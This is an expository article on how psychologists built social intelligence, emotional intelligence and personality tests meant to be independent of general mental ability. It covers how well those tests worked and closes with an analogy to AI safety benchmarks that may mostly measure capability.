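# Psychological tests built to be independent of general ability: how they were made, how well they worked, and what this means for AI safety benchmarks

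## What it means for a test to be independent of ability

Psychological tests use questions or tasks to measure differences between people. The oldest and best studied measure abilities such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and reasoning. People who do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, a pattern psychologists attribute to a common factor called general mental ability, or g. From the 1920s on, psychologists also built tests of attributes they believed were distinct from g, such as social and emotional intelligence, personality and integrity. How much the scores on these tests reflect g varies a great deal with how the tests were made and scored. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now face a similar problem, because some tests of how safely an AI model behaves may mostly measure how capable the model is.

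### The first social intelligence tests

The problem appeared early, with social intelligence. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed dividing intelligence into three kinds, for dealing with ideas, objects and people. He defined social intelligence, the kind for dealing with people, as both understanding others and the capacity "to act wisely in human relations". Weis and Süß (2005) point out in *Social Intelligence*, a review of the measures, that most later researchers rely on Thorndike's definition, though only one other author kept both parts.

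Within a few years, Fred Moss, a psychologist at George Washington University in Washington, D.C., had a test meant to identify which students were "good mixers" and would get on in life. The university's 1,200 students were facing the new test in October 1925, The Harvard Crimson (1925) reported. Several thousand people had already tried it. *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, in Scientific American, later analyzed 7,000 people's scores for general readers.

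A revised short form of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test has five parts. The test taker solves social problems, picks out previously studied faces from a larger set of photographs, marks statements about human behavior true or false, names the state of mind behind a quoted remark, and chooses the best ending for a joke. None of the parts requires the test taker to deal with another person.

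Scores on the test correlated as high as .70 with verbal intelligence, according to Weis and Süß, and showed no convincing agreement with other measures of social intelligence. (A correlation runs from −1 through 0, no linear relation, to 1, a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variance, or spread, in one score that the other accounts for, so .70 means about half.) Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, published the most damaging analysis in 1936. It covered the five parts of the social test and five parts of the same university's Mental Alertness Test, a conventional test of ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, reprinted the correlations for six of the ten parts:

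| | Names and faces (social) | Sense of humor (social) | Mental states (social) | Learning (alertness) | Comprehension (alertness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of humor (social) | .30 | | | | |
| Mental states (social) | .23 | .31 | | | |
| Learning (alertness) | .31 | .31 | .35 | | |
| Comprehension (alertness) | .29 | .48 | .35 | .38 | |
| Vocabulary (alertness) | .30 | .40 | .47 | .58 | .48 |

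On average, the three social parts correlate .28 with each other and .36 with the alertness parts. For example, how well someone sees the point of a joke predicts their reading comprehension better than it predicts their memory for faces. If the social parts measured one thing and the alertness parts another, the social parts should correlate more with each other than with the alertness parts.

In 1937 Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein reviewed the attempts to measure social intelligence. They judged that the George Washington test depended so heavily on skill with words and ideas that differences in ordinary intelligence hid any differences in social intelligence. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown social intelligence to be a single trait, not that it didn't exist. People kept giving the test into the early 1960s. In the Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story*,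 the psychologist Frank Landy later described four decades of work on social intelligence as a largely mindless search for anything that correlated with a badly conceived test.

One holdout was J. P. Guilford, who with colleagues replaced most of the words with pictures. In one of their tests people match facial expressions, and in another they complete a cartoon strip. The group reported no substantial correlation with general ability. Weis and Süß collect later results that are less favorable. In a 1991 study by Riggio, Messamer and Throckmorton, Guilford's picture tests loaded on the same factor as a standard vocabulary test and had almost no relation to what people reported about their own social skills. Replacing words with pictures may make a test less dependent on general ability, but it did not reliably make these tests independent of it.

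### General mental ability and the other basic terms

All fifteen correlations in the table are positive, as researchers nearly always find with tests of ability. In 1904 Charles Spearman made this pattern the basis of g, a general factor. He proposed that every test draws partly on g and partly on something specific to that test. Psychologists still disagree about whether g reflects a single capacity or the combined effect of many overlapping processes. Researchers can measure how much a test score reflects g without settling that question.

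A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. In the table, vocabulary has the highest average correlation with the other five parts (.45) and memory for names and faces has the lowest (.29), so they would have the highest and lowest loadings in a single-factor analysis. When factors are uncorrelated, a test's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. For example, g explains 36 percent of the variance in a test with a g loading of .60.

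*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that psychologists suppose people have and show in their test performance. Verbal skill, honesty and social intelligence are examples. Psychologists can't observe constructs directly, so they rely on test scores, which contain random error. A person who takes the same test twice may guess luckily the first time and misread a question the second. Reliability is the share of score variance that is not random error. Researchers estimate it by, for instance, correlating scores from two sittings or two halves of a test.

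Criterion validity is the correlation between a test score and an outcome the test should predict, such as theft at work or a supervisor's rating. An employer who already tests for ability also needs to know how much a new test improves the prediction. This improvement is called incremental validity, and overlap with g can reduce it to zero. Suppose a social skills test correlates .30 with supervisors' ratings, while g correlates .50 with the ratings and .60 with the test. The product of .50 and .60 is .30, so g accounts for the test's entire correlation with the ratings, and the test adds nothing once the employer knows an applicant's g. If the test were uncorrelated with g, the same .30 correlation would raise the explained share of the variance in ratings from 25 to 34 percent.

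### Zero correlation and distinctness

A psychologist who promises a test "independent of intelligence" may mean that its scores don't correlate with g, or that it measures a different attribute from g, which may well correlate with g. People often confuse these two claims. Height and weight are different attributes even though taller people tend to be heavier, so a test can correlate with g and still measure something else. A score made of coin tosses has zero correlation with g but measures nothing.

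How a test should correlate with g depends on how its builder defines the construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's standard account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe, and the builder validates a test by checking whether scores behave as the network implies. In one of their examples, someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge. If a supposed creativity test then correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 percent (.40 squared) of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. Someone who thought creative people need a stock of knowledge would instead expect a positive correlation and would worry if there were none.

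A correlation can also have the right sign but be too large. Early intelligence testers selected questions that older children passed more often than younger ones, but Cronbach and Meehl remark that an item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because it would measure little more than age. Similarly, the psychologists who built tests of emotional intelligence with right and wrong answers regarded reasoning about emotions as a kind of reasoning, so they wanted scores to correlate with g, but not very highly. There is much less reason to want a test of honesty at work to correlate with g at all.

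This means that a test builder who finds an unwanted correlation with g can claim afterwards that the theory predicted it. To guard against this, Cronbach and Meehl required builders to set out their network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and to give up the claim if results kept going against it. They added that a user who rejects the builder's theory cannot accept the builder's validation either, and has to validate the test again.

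### What people can do and what they tend to do

Some of the disagreement about ability goes back to the distinction between maximal and typical performance, which Lee Cronbach's textbooks made familiar. Tests of maximal performance give people a task with better and worse answers, and the people taking them know they should do their best. Vocabulary tests and the George Washington test are examples. Tests of typical performance are meant to measure what a person usually does when nobody has set a task, such as whether they lose their temper easily or keep appointments.

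When a question has a correct answer and people are trying to find it, g can affect the score, because it helps people find correct answers. Asking people about their habits removes much of this influence, but the accuracy of the answers then depends on people's honesty and self-knowledge. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which researchers told people either to tell the truth or to make themselves look good to an employer. If scores differ greatly between the two instructions, they can only partly be treated as a record of typical behavior.

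A third method is to watch people in a social situation. On the evidence in Weis and Süß, this separated social intelligence from academic intelligence somewhat better than paper tests did. Ford and Tisak (1983) had raters judge how people behaved in an interview. The social measures correlated more with each other than with academic intelligence, and they formed a separate factor. Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward (1984) asked people to play a doctor interviewing a patient and found few substantial correlations with academic tests, some of them negative. Stricker and Rock (1990) got weaker results with video scenes. Their social measures correlated from −.08 to .37 with each other, and the part that people answered in writing correlated .30 with verbal ability. People in a staged interview know they are being rated, so even the better results reflect something closer to maximal than to typical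 performance.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Truman Kelley, an American psychologist and statistician, warned in 1927 against assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. Psychologists call this assumption the jangle fallacy. Kelley's example, according to Wikipedia, was "achievement" and "intelligence", which people treated as separate although the measures overlapped heavily. The jingle fallacy is to assume that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name. Both fallacies persist. *Overarching Principles for the Organization of Socioemotional Constructs* finds them among measures of how people handle emotions and social situations, and *Read My Lips* (2025) proposes a temporary moratorium on new constructs in industrial and organizational psychology.

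Campbell and Fiske turned a warning like Kelley's into a procedure. Psychologists had long rejected tests for correlating too little with what they should measure. Campbell and Fiske added that a test can also fail because of "too high correlations with other tests from which they were intended to differ". A new test therefore needs evidence of both convergent validity, which means that it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity, which means that it does not merely measure some other known trait.

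They also insisted that a score always mixes the trait with the method of measuring it. Edward Thorndike had noticed in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices, a figure that has more to do with raters than with teachers. To separate trait from method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each and set out all the correlations in a grid, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske then look for the following:

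- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method, which few tests manage.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method one uses.

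Campbell and Fiske called the George Washington test the classic case of a test that failed because of high correlations between traits. Robert Thorndike had not designed his study as a matrix, but they read it as one by treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as three methods, each applied once to social intelligence and once to mental alertness. The social parts correlated .23 to .31 with one another, which weakly meets the first requirement. But pairs that shared neither trait nor method correlated .29 to .40, so the case for a separate social trait fails. Campbell and Fiske then swapped the roles, treating the three activities as traits and social or abstract content as the method. Comprehension and vocabulary now held up to some extent as separate abilities. The scores reflected what kind of mental work people were good at much more than whether that work concerned people.

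Researchers still use the scheme. Marsh et al. recently extended it with latent correlations, which are correlations between the underlying traits, estimated with measurement error removed.

### Putting a number on the ability in a score

The simplest indicator of a test's independence from ability is its observed correlation with a measure of g. This correlation usually underestimates how closely the two attributes are related, because random error in either score weakens it. Spearman corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

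r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(reliability of test × reliability of ability measure)

If a new test correlates .40 with an ability test, and their reliabilities are .70 and .85, the correlation corrected for measurement error is .40 divided by .77 (the square root of .70 × .85), or .52. The correction raises the shared variance from 16 percent to 27 percent.

When tests are unreliable, the correction can be large. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study in which Kelley and Krey scored schoolchildren's honesty and poise from a word-association test. The two scores correlated .37, which looks low enough for two different traits. But their reliabilities were only .38 and .42, and the corrected correlation is .93, so the test barely distinguished honesty from poise. A test builder can therefore make a test look independent of ability by making it unreliable. If the test in the worked example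 had a reliability of .30 instead of .70, its observed correlation with g would drop from .40 to .26, even though it still measured the same thing.

The correction depends on the reliability estimates, and where these are too low it overshoots, sometimes giving impossible correlations above 1. The corrected figure estimates how strongly the attributes themselves are related, so an employer choosing people on their actual scores, errors included, has more use for the uncorrected figure.

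A single ability test measures g, the general factor, imperfectly, so researchers often give a battery of tests and estimate each test's loading on g. They then have to decide how g relates to the narrower factors. For example, a battery might have three academic subtests (vocabulary, arithmetic, number series) and three social ones (naming the emotion in a photographed face, judging a tone of voice, choosing the best reply in a written quarrel).

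In a hierarchical, or higher-order, model, the social subtests load on a social factor and the social factor loads on g. Suppose the faces subtest loads .70 on the social factor, and the social factor loads .80 on g. The social factor then explains 49 percent of the variance in the faces score, but 64 percent of the social factor's own variance comes from g. The 49 percent therefore divides into 31 percent that comes from g through the social factor and 18 percent that is specifically social. A test builder who reported the full 49 percent as evidence of social skill would mostly be reporting the effect of g. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* compares this to a large power station that sends its current to a city through a small one, so that the small station seems to produce more than it does. The article says that g explains more than half of the narrower factor's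 variance once that factor's loading on g passes .50, but this threshold applies to the squared loading, and the loading itself has to pass about .71.

In a bifactor model, each subtest loads directly on g and, separately, on one narrower factor that is uncorrelated with g. *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* describes this arrangement in detail. In the invented battery, faces might load .40 on g and .55 on the social factor (16 and 30 percent of the variance), and the written quarrel .65 on g and .25 on the social factor (42 and 6 percent). The builder can see that the quarrel subtest is largely a test of g while the faces subtest is not. The builder could not have seen this in the hierarchical model, which forces the ratio of g to social skill to be the same on all three social subtests. Bifactor models also usually fit data from ability batteries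 better, but their extra adjustable parameters make this weaker evidence in their favor.

Watching people take the test, as Cronbach and Meehl recommend, provides evidence beyond correlations and loadings. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, the score partly measures reading, whatever the correlations are.

People who build AI safety benchmarks need the same distinctions. A safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, meant to show how safely an AI model behaves. Capability, meaning how well a model does on tasks in general, is roughly the counterpart of g in people. *Safetywashing* (2024) warned that developers could pass off gains in capability as gains in safety, because many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks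 and found that, for some kinds of safety, the benchmarks agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with one another, the same pattern as in the George Washington test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) does not treat even a null result as proof of discriminant validity when the margin of error is wide. With twenty models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with true values from about −.44 to .44. Builders also have to decide what correlation they should want. A model has to understand a disguised request for help with a crime before it can refuse on the right grounds, so a benchmark of such requests ought to correlate with capability to some degree, but it is hard to see why a benchmark of whether models lie when lying is to their advantage should do so at all.

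## Emotional intelligence tests with right and wrong answers

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced emotional intelligence in 1990 as a part of social intelligence. They defined it as the ability to monitor one's own and other people's feelings, tell them apart, and use them to guide thinking and acting. Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller made the term famous and stretched it to cover motivation, persistence and hope, which Brackett et al. (2016) place outside emotional intelligence strictly defined. Tests based on the wider meaning are mostly self-report questionnaires. Salovey, Mayer and their colleague David Caruso kept the narrower meaning and wrote a test made of problems with better and worse answers, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which came out in 2002. For a long time no other test covered their whole theory, so most research on emotional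 intelligence as an ability relies on it.

### What the test asks people to do

The MSCEIT has 141 items in eight tasks, two for each of four "branches" of ability. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer (2018), in *Emotional Intelligence as an Ability*, describe the tasks:

- Perceiving emotions: people rate how strongly each of five emotions shows in a photographed face, then do the same for landscapes and abstract art.
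- Facilitating thought: they judge which moods would help with a given activity, and compare emotions to sensations such as colors and temperatures.
- Understanding emotions: they answer multiple-choice questions about how feelings change over time and which feelings combine into a more complex one.
- Managing emotions: they read short stories and rate how well several responses would handle a character's feelings or relationships.

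These tests measure maximal performance, meaning the best people can do rather than what they usually do. Someone who knows what would calm an angry friend may still shout back. In *Emotional Intelligence*, an overview of the field, Joseph and Newman (2015) also report the criticism that the test omits parts of the theory it is based on, including how well people express emotions and notice their own. Matching emotions to colors, on the other hand, may draw on a quite different ability.

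### Who decides which answers are correct

There is no objective record of how much fear a face shows, so Mayer and his colleagues first proposed scoring by general consensus, which credits each answer with the proportion of a large sample who chose it. If 40 percent of people see some anger in a face and 10 percent see extreme anger, the first answer earns .40 and the second .10. They argued that emotional expressions and the words for them evolved, so most people should read them correctly.

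Consensus scoring makes it hard to write a difficult question. On an ordinary ability test, a difficult question is one that most people get wrong. Under consensus scoring, the most popular answer is always the best one, so if most people mistake a forced smile for happiness, the few who recognize that it is forced lose points. Consistent with this, the MSCEIT measured low scorers more precisely than high scorers.

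The test's developers then recommended scoring by expert consensus. Twenty-one members of the International Society for Research on Emotion had taken the test at a conference in 2000, and each answer earned the proportion of them who chose it, so an answer chosen by 81 percent earned .81. According to Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer, expert and public scoring correlated at .91 for the answers and .98 for people's total scores. This can reassure anyone who worried that the public was wrong about emotions, but it also means that expert scoring did little to reward people who understand emotions better than the average person does.

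Two other methods avoid voting. Target scoring compares the test taker's answer with what the person in the picture or story reported feeling, but it suits only some questions, and that person may have reacted unusually. The other method takes the correct answers from a theory of which situations cause which emotions, as Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts did for their Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (2008), so errors in the theory can make the scoring wrong.

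None of these methods was an attempt to keep g out of the scores.

### How much overlap with intelligence the authors wanted

In 1999 Mayer, Caruso and Salovey set out three standards that emotional intelligence had to meet to count as an intelligence. It had to consist of mental performance rather than preferred ways of behaving. Its abilities had to correlate with one another and with established kinds of intelligence, while remaining distinct from them, so a test with no correlation with g would have failed. The abilities also had to develop with age and experience.

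The standards gave a direction for the correlation but no figure. In 2016, Mayer, Caruso and Salovey revised their theory and placed emotional intelligence in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the most widely used map of human abilities, which has g at the top and "broad" abilities such as verbal knowledge and visual processing beneath it. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) now gives an expected correlation of about .60 between emotional intelligence and the other broad abilities, once a factor model has removed measurement error. If two abilities have only g in common and load on it equally, a correlation of .60 implies that each has a g loading close to .8 (.775 × .775 = .60).

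By then, however, researchers had already found a loading of .80. The expectation fits the data well, but it was not a prediction the data could have refuted. The authors also receive royalties from the test's publisher.

### MacCann and colleagues' study of 688 students

The finding came from MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*. They gave 688 college and community college students fifteen ability tests and six tasks from the MSCEIT. The ability tests included three for each of five broad abilities: fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge), quantitative reasoning, visual processing, and retrieval from memory. The MSCEIT tasks included two each for perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. They left out the facilitating thought branch, which earlier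 analyses had failed to separate from the others.

They compared eight models. Three used only the emotional tasks, and the other five used all 21 tests and differed in where they put the emotional ones:

- Every test reflects g and nothing else.
- The five broad abilities and the three emotional branches are eight separate factors, free to correlate.
- All eight factors come directly under g.
- The three branches come under a factor of emotional intelligence, which comes under g beside the five broad abilities.
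- Every test loads on g and, separately, on one of the eight narrower factors (the bifactor model).

Two of the models fit adequately, one with eight correlated factors and one with a factor of emotional intelligence under g. In the second model, emotional intelligence loaded .80 on g, so g accounted for 64 percent of its variance. MacCann and colleagues concluded that emotional intelligence is a broad ability with about the same standing as fluid intelligence or visual processing.

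The .80 belongs to emotional intelligence as a whole and hides large differences between tasks. The bifactor model brings them out:

| MSCEIT task | Loading on g | Loading on its own emotional factor | Variance from g | Variance from the emotional factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, one task | .78 | .41 | 61% | 17% |
| Understanding, the other task | .73 | .41 | 53% | 17% |
| Faces | .36 | .44 | 13% | 19% |

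A high score on either understanding task reflects a student's general ability much more than any separate skill with emotions. The faces task depends much less on g and is a fairly independent measure. But it is not a very good one, because g and the perception factor together explain only about a third of its variance. The rest is random error or something specific to the task.

There are several reasons not to rely on the second decimal place. The bifactor model was not one of the two models that fit adequately. Each emotional factor is also estimated from only two tasks, so it depends entirely on the part of their correlation that g cannot explain. For the understanding tasks, this part is about .17 (.41 × .41). Anything else the two tasks share adds to it, and both use a multiple-choice format that tasks in the other branches do not.

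MacCann and colleagues also obtained some loadings above 1, which are impossible because they imply that some other part of the variance is negative. Such loadings tend to appear when a factor has too few tests, the sample is small for the model, or the model is wrong. Any single loading is therefore less trustworthy than the broad pattern, in which understanding is much closer to g than faces.

### Other tests and other people

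All six emotional tasks came from the MSCEIT, so the result might have been specific to that test. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, repeated the analysis on 830 adults with different tests. Participants named the emotion shown in ten photographs of eyes. They also took short written tests of understanding emotions (19 situations) and managing emotions (18 situations). To measure general ability, they completed nine letter and number series and sixteen verbal reasoning problems.

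The three emotional tests correlated more strongly with one another (.50 on average) than with the two ability tests (.38 on average). The George Washington test of the 1920s had shown the opposite pattern. Correcting for measurement error raises the two averages to about .76 and .52, which widens the gap because the emotional tests were less reliable (.59 to .74) than the ability tests (.81 and .83).

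As in 2014, the model that fit best gave the three emotional branches a factor of their own beneath g. Evans and colleagues found that it scored .939 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and .90 is the usual minimum. A model that placed the branches directly under g scored .903. Emotional intelligence loaded .70 on g, and fluid intelligence loaded .74.

This model also had to be adjusted, because one estimate went out of range. The researchers set the part of crystallized intelligence that g did not explain to zero, which makes g and crystallized intelligence identical in the model. Sixteen verbal problems were the only measure of crystallized intelligence, so the .70 is in effect a correlation between emotional intelligence and verbal reasoning. None of the bifactor models produced a solution, so there is no breakdown by task to compare with the one for the MSCEIT. Evans and colleagues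 suggest this happened because they analyzed single items instead of whole tests, and they did not consider it a problem.

Both studies give a closer link with g than most of the literature does. Joseph and Newman, in a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) that they published as *Emotional Intelligence* (2010), found a correlation of only .10 between perceiving emotions and cognitive ability. All 21 studies had used the MSCEIT. Other researchers later pooled 352 correlations from 15,333 people and a wider range of tests. Fluid and crystallized intelligence gave equivalent results, and combined they correlated with the branches as follows:

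| Branch | Correlation with intelligence | People |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding emotions | .43 | 11,524 |
| Managing emotions | .20 | 11,359 |
| Perceiving emotions | .20 | 9,636 |
| Facilitating thought | .19 | 7,254 |

For perceiving emotions, the correlation also depended on what people had to look at or listen to.

The branches fall in the same order as in the 2014 study, and the correlation for faces is also about the size that study implies. A task that loads .36 on g should correlate about .25 with an ability test that loads .70 on g. For understanding, the same calculation gives .51 to .55, noticeably more than .43, so the link between understanding and g may have been unusually strong among the 688 students.

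Emotional intelligence as a whole loads .70 or .80 on g, even though three of its four branches correlate only about .20 with intelligence. Measurement error explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably arises because the overall factor is statistically very close to understanding emotions, the branch with the most g in it. When Evans and colleagues analyzed the emotional tests alone, they had to treat understanding as identical to overall emotional intelligence to get a usable solution. In the data for the MSCEIT's successor, understanding also loaded 1.0 on the overall factor.

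### The 2025 revision

The successor, MSCEIT 2, drops voting. Eight psychologists with published research on emotion received manuals of 12 to 22 pages that summarized the evidence on each branch. They gave every answer full, partial or no credit, discussed their disagreements, and discarded questions without a clear answer. Mayer and colleagues call this veridical scoring, and it means that a popular answer can now be wrong, as on other ability tests.

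The new test has 83 scored items, including short videos of faces, and nearly all items use multiple choice or ranking. The original test's rating scales distorted the results because some people favor the high end of a scale and others the low end, regardless of what they think about the emotion. The new test's overall score has a reliability of .88, compared with .91 to .93 for the longer original.

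Better scoring did not fully correct the test's imprecision at high scores. The average score is 100, and the 95 percent margin of error is about 15 points either way for a score of 130, compared with 9 points for a score of 85. Mayer and colleagues had removed easy items and stopped giving partial credit on the videos to make the test harder. They suspect that tests of reasoning about people may generally have this limitation.

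Participants in the five studies that introduced the MSCEIT 2 did not take an intelligence test. Mayer and colleagues argue that the MSCEIT 2 measures a broad intelligence because earlier research classified emotional intelligence as one, and because the test's branches correlate highly with one another, as parts of one broad ability should. These correlations are weak evidence that the test measures something distinct from g, since the branches of a test that measured only g would also correlate highly. The perceiving emotions branch also correlated only .52 to .57 with the other branches, below the minimum of .60 that Mayer and colleagues had set.

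There is indirect evidence about g in a comparison of the two versions. When 221 people took both about two weeks apart, the overall scores correlated .69, after corrections for measurement error and for the sample's narrow range of scores. The new overall score correlated much more strongly with one branch of the old test than with the others:

| Branch of the original MSCEIT | Correlation with the MSCEIT 2 overall score |
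|---|---|
| Understanding | .91 |
| Managing | .53 |
| Facilitating | .50 |
| Perceiving | .38 |

So the new total resembles the old understanding score more than it resembles the old total. Because understanding was the branch closest to g, the revision may well have made the overall score more dependent on general ability. Item selection could have contributed to this. The test's developers removed most of the items that loaded below .20 on its own general factor, and if that factor mostly reflects understanding, the remaining items would tend to be more related to g. Only a study that gives people both the MSCEIT 2 and a proper set of ability tests can settle this.

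### What the scores add to prediction

Emotional intelligence, as measured by tests with right and wrong answers, does not predict success at work better than intelligence does, contrary to the claims of popular books. Joseph and Newman's 2010 meta-analysis found that such tests explained an extra 0.2 percent of the variance in job performance beyond what general mental ability and the Big Five personality traits explained. A second meta-analysis, by O'Boyle and colleagues, found an extra 0.4 percent. If an employer's existing tests correlate .50 with performance, explaining an extra 0.2 percent of the variance raises the correlation to .502.

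O'Boyle and colleagues nevertheless sound much more favorable in *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (2010). They compared three kinds of emotional intelligence measure, two of which rely on self-report, and found corrected correlations with job performance of .24 to .30. They also judged all three to be of substantial relative importance. The two accounts are consistent. With a correlation of .24, the scores alone explain almost 6 percent of the variance in performance, but nearly all of this overlaps with ability and personality. The favorable verdict comes from dominance analysis, which averages a predictor's contribution over every combination of the others, so a test gets some credit for information that another test would also have supplied. For an employer who already has the other tests, the 0.4 percent is the relevant figure.

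The tests did somewhat better in jobs with "emotional labor", where people have to manage their feelings in front of customers or patients. According to Joseph and Newman, the tests added 1.5 percent in these jobs. This is still small, but a larger effect in these jobs is consistent with the theory.

The results for grades are similar. In 2020 MacCann and another group of colleagues pooled the research on academic performance and found that ability-scored emotional intelligence explained an additional 1.7 percent of the variance in grades after intelligence and personality. Understanding emotions alone added 3.9 percent, and managing emotions alone added 3.6 percent. Some of the gain for understanding may come from general ability that the intelligence tests in those studies missed, since short ability tests measure g imperfectly and scores for understanding emotions depend heavily on g.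 That explanation works less well for managing emotions, which correlates much less with intelligence.

Claims about emotional intelligence and relationships are stronger than the evidence for them. *The Science of Emotional Intelligence* (2005) lists personal and work relationships among the outcomes that emotional intelligence predicts. One of the better studies, by Paulo Lopes and colleagues in 2005, found that students with higher scores for managing emotions received more favorable nominations from their peers, even after controlling for personality and for verbal and fluid intelligence, but it had only 76 participants. Emotional skill should matter most, and general ability least, in friendship, so larger studies of this kind would be more useful than another study of grades.

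### Redundant, or a real kind of intelligence?

Critics take the loading of .80 to mean that nearly two thirds of emotional intelligence is g under a new name, a case of the jangle fallacy. Defenders reply that fluid intelligence and visual processing also load highly on g, and nobody calls them redundant. Both sides would expect a high loading, so it cannot show which is right.

They disagree about the remaining third. If emotional intelligence were only g, then after controlling for g, scores on different emotional intelligence tests would not correlate with each other or predict anything else.

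The evidence favors the defenders on the first point. Evans and colleagues' model fit clearly better when the emotional tests had a factor of their own. That factor may partly reflect a shared format, because two of the three emotional tests describe situations in writing. The third, the eyes test, uses photographs, yet it correlated more strongly with the two written emotional tests (.43 and .48) than with the ability tests (.28 and .39). These differences are modest, but a shared format can't explain them.

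The evidence that these tests predict outcomes is weaker. The gains in prediction for emotional labor jobs and for grades are small but not zero, and *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence?* reports that scores on a newer test, the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, still predicted adjustment and motivation after accounting for fluid intelligence. So the tests probably measure something besides g, but it adds too little to be of much use to an employer who already tests for ability and personality.

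The balance also differs by branch, which is awkward for the theory. Understanding emotions, which is central to emotional intelligence as these tests measure it, is the hardest branch to distinguish from g. Perceiving emotions is much easier to distinguish, but it correlates weakly enough with the other branches that Mayer and colleagues discuss whether it might be a separate broad intelligence.

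## Questionnaires about personality and emotional skill

Most personality tests, and many integrity tests, ask people how they usually behave, so general mental ability does not directly raise the score. Respondents typically rate statements such as "I make friends easily" on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and there is no correct answer. If both answer truthfully, a very intelligent introvert will score lower on extraversion than a less intelligent extravert.

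### What answering an item involves

Answering a questionnaire item still takes some thought. *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* (Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) follows a standard four-step model. The respondent reads and understands the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and selects the answer that fits best. For "I make friends easily", the respondent remembers times they met new people, judges how typical those times were, and decides whether they justify "agree" or "strongly agree".

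The first step depends on reading, so long sentences, rare words and negations can be hard for weaker readers. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, point out that teenagers' answers become more reliable between 12 and 18. Below age 13, many items do not group with the other items for the same trait, as they do in adults. In a study of adults by Mõttus, Allik and Pullman, 30 of 35 personality scales were more reliable among people of high ability than among those of low ability, although the difference was statistically significant for only seven.

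People need self-knowledge to recall and judge their own behavior. Kyllonen and Kell report that people's ratings of their own traits correlate only .29 to .41 with other people's ratings of them. Some of the disagreement arises because observers see only part of a person's life, but some people probably also judge themselves inaccurately.

PISA 2012, an international survey of 15-year-olds, provides clearer evidence about judgment. It asked students to rate imaginary teachers, including one who sets homework every other day and always returns the answers before examinations, and another who sets it once a week and never returns the answers in time. Some students rated the second teacher as at least as concerned about students' learning as the first. Among about 250,000 students in 52 countries, those who made errors of this kind scored about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations lower in mathematics,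 reading and problem solving. Ability doesn't explain all of this difference, since students who didn't care about the survey would have done badly on both the ratings and the tests.

At the last step, choosing an answer, some people agree with almost everything. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, that people accept a statement as they read it and only then reconsider whether it is true. Reconsidering takes effort, so people with less ability or motivation may skip it. In earlier studies that Schneider and colleagues review, people with lower ability agreed more often regardless of content and gave more conflicting answers to similar questions.

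Careless or confused answers mostly add random error, which makes the questionnaire less reliable but creates little correlation with g. Agreeing with every statement is a more serious problem, because people of lower ability tend to do it more. If all ten items on a scale describe hard work, a person who agrees with all of them looks very conscientious, so people of lower ability will tend to score too high. Test builders can largely prevent this by reversing half the items ("I am lazy"), so that someone who agrees with everything scores in the middle of the scale.

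Schneider and colleagues describe the links between ability and answering patterns as consistent but modest. So when people answer honestly, ability mainly affects how accurately they describe themselves. Ability matters more when they are trying to impress an employer, because more able people are better at faking.

### The Big Five and general mental ability

Most research on personality uses the Big Five, a set of broad traits that psychologists derived from which descriptions of people tend to go together. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled several hundred samples for each trait. The correlations below are averages, corrected for measurement error in both the questionnaires and the ability tests.

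| Trait | What high scorers are like | Samples | People | Correlation with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious, imaginative, interested in ideas and art | 368 | 280,446 | .26 |
| Conscientiousness | Organized, hardworking, dependable | 369 | 345,165 | .01 |
| Extraversion | Sociable, assertive, energetic | 502 | 393,929 | −.02 |
| Agreeableness | Kind, cooperative, polite | 375 | 329,621 | −.01 |
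| Neuroticism | Anxious, moody, easily upset | 571 | 403,087 | −.08 |

General ability (g) explains about 7 percent of the variance in openness and less than 1 percent in every other personality trait. By comparison, factor models estimate that it explains 49 to 64 percent of the variance in emotional intelligence when measured by tests with right and wrong answers.

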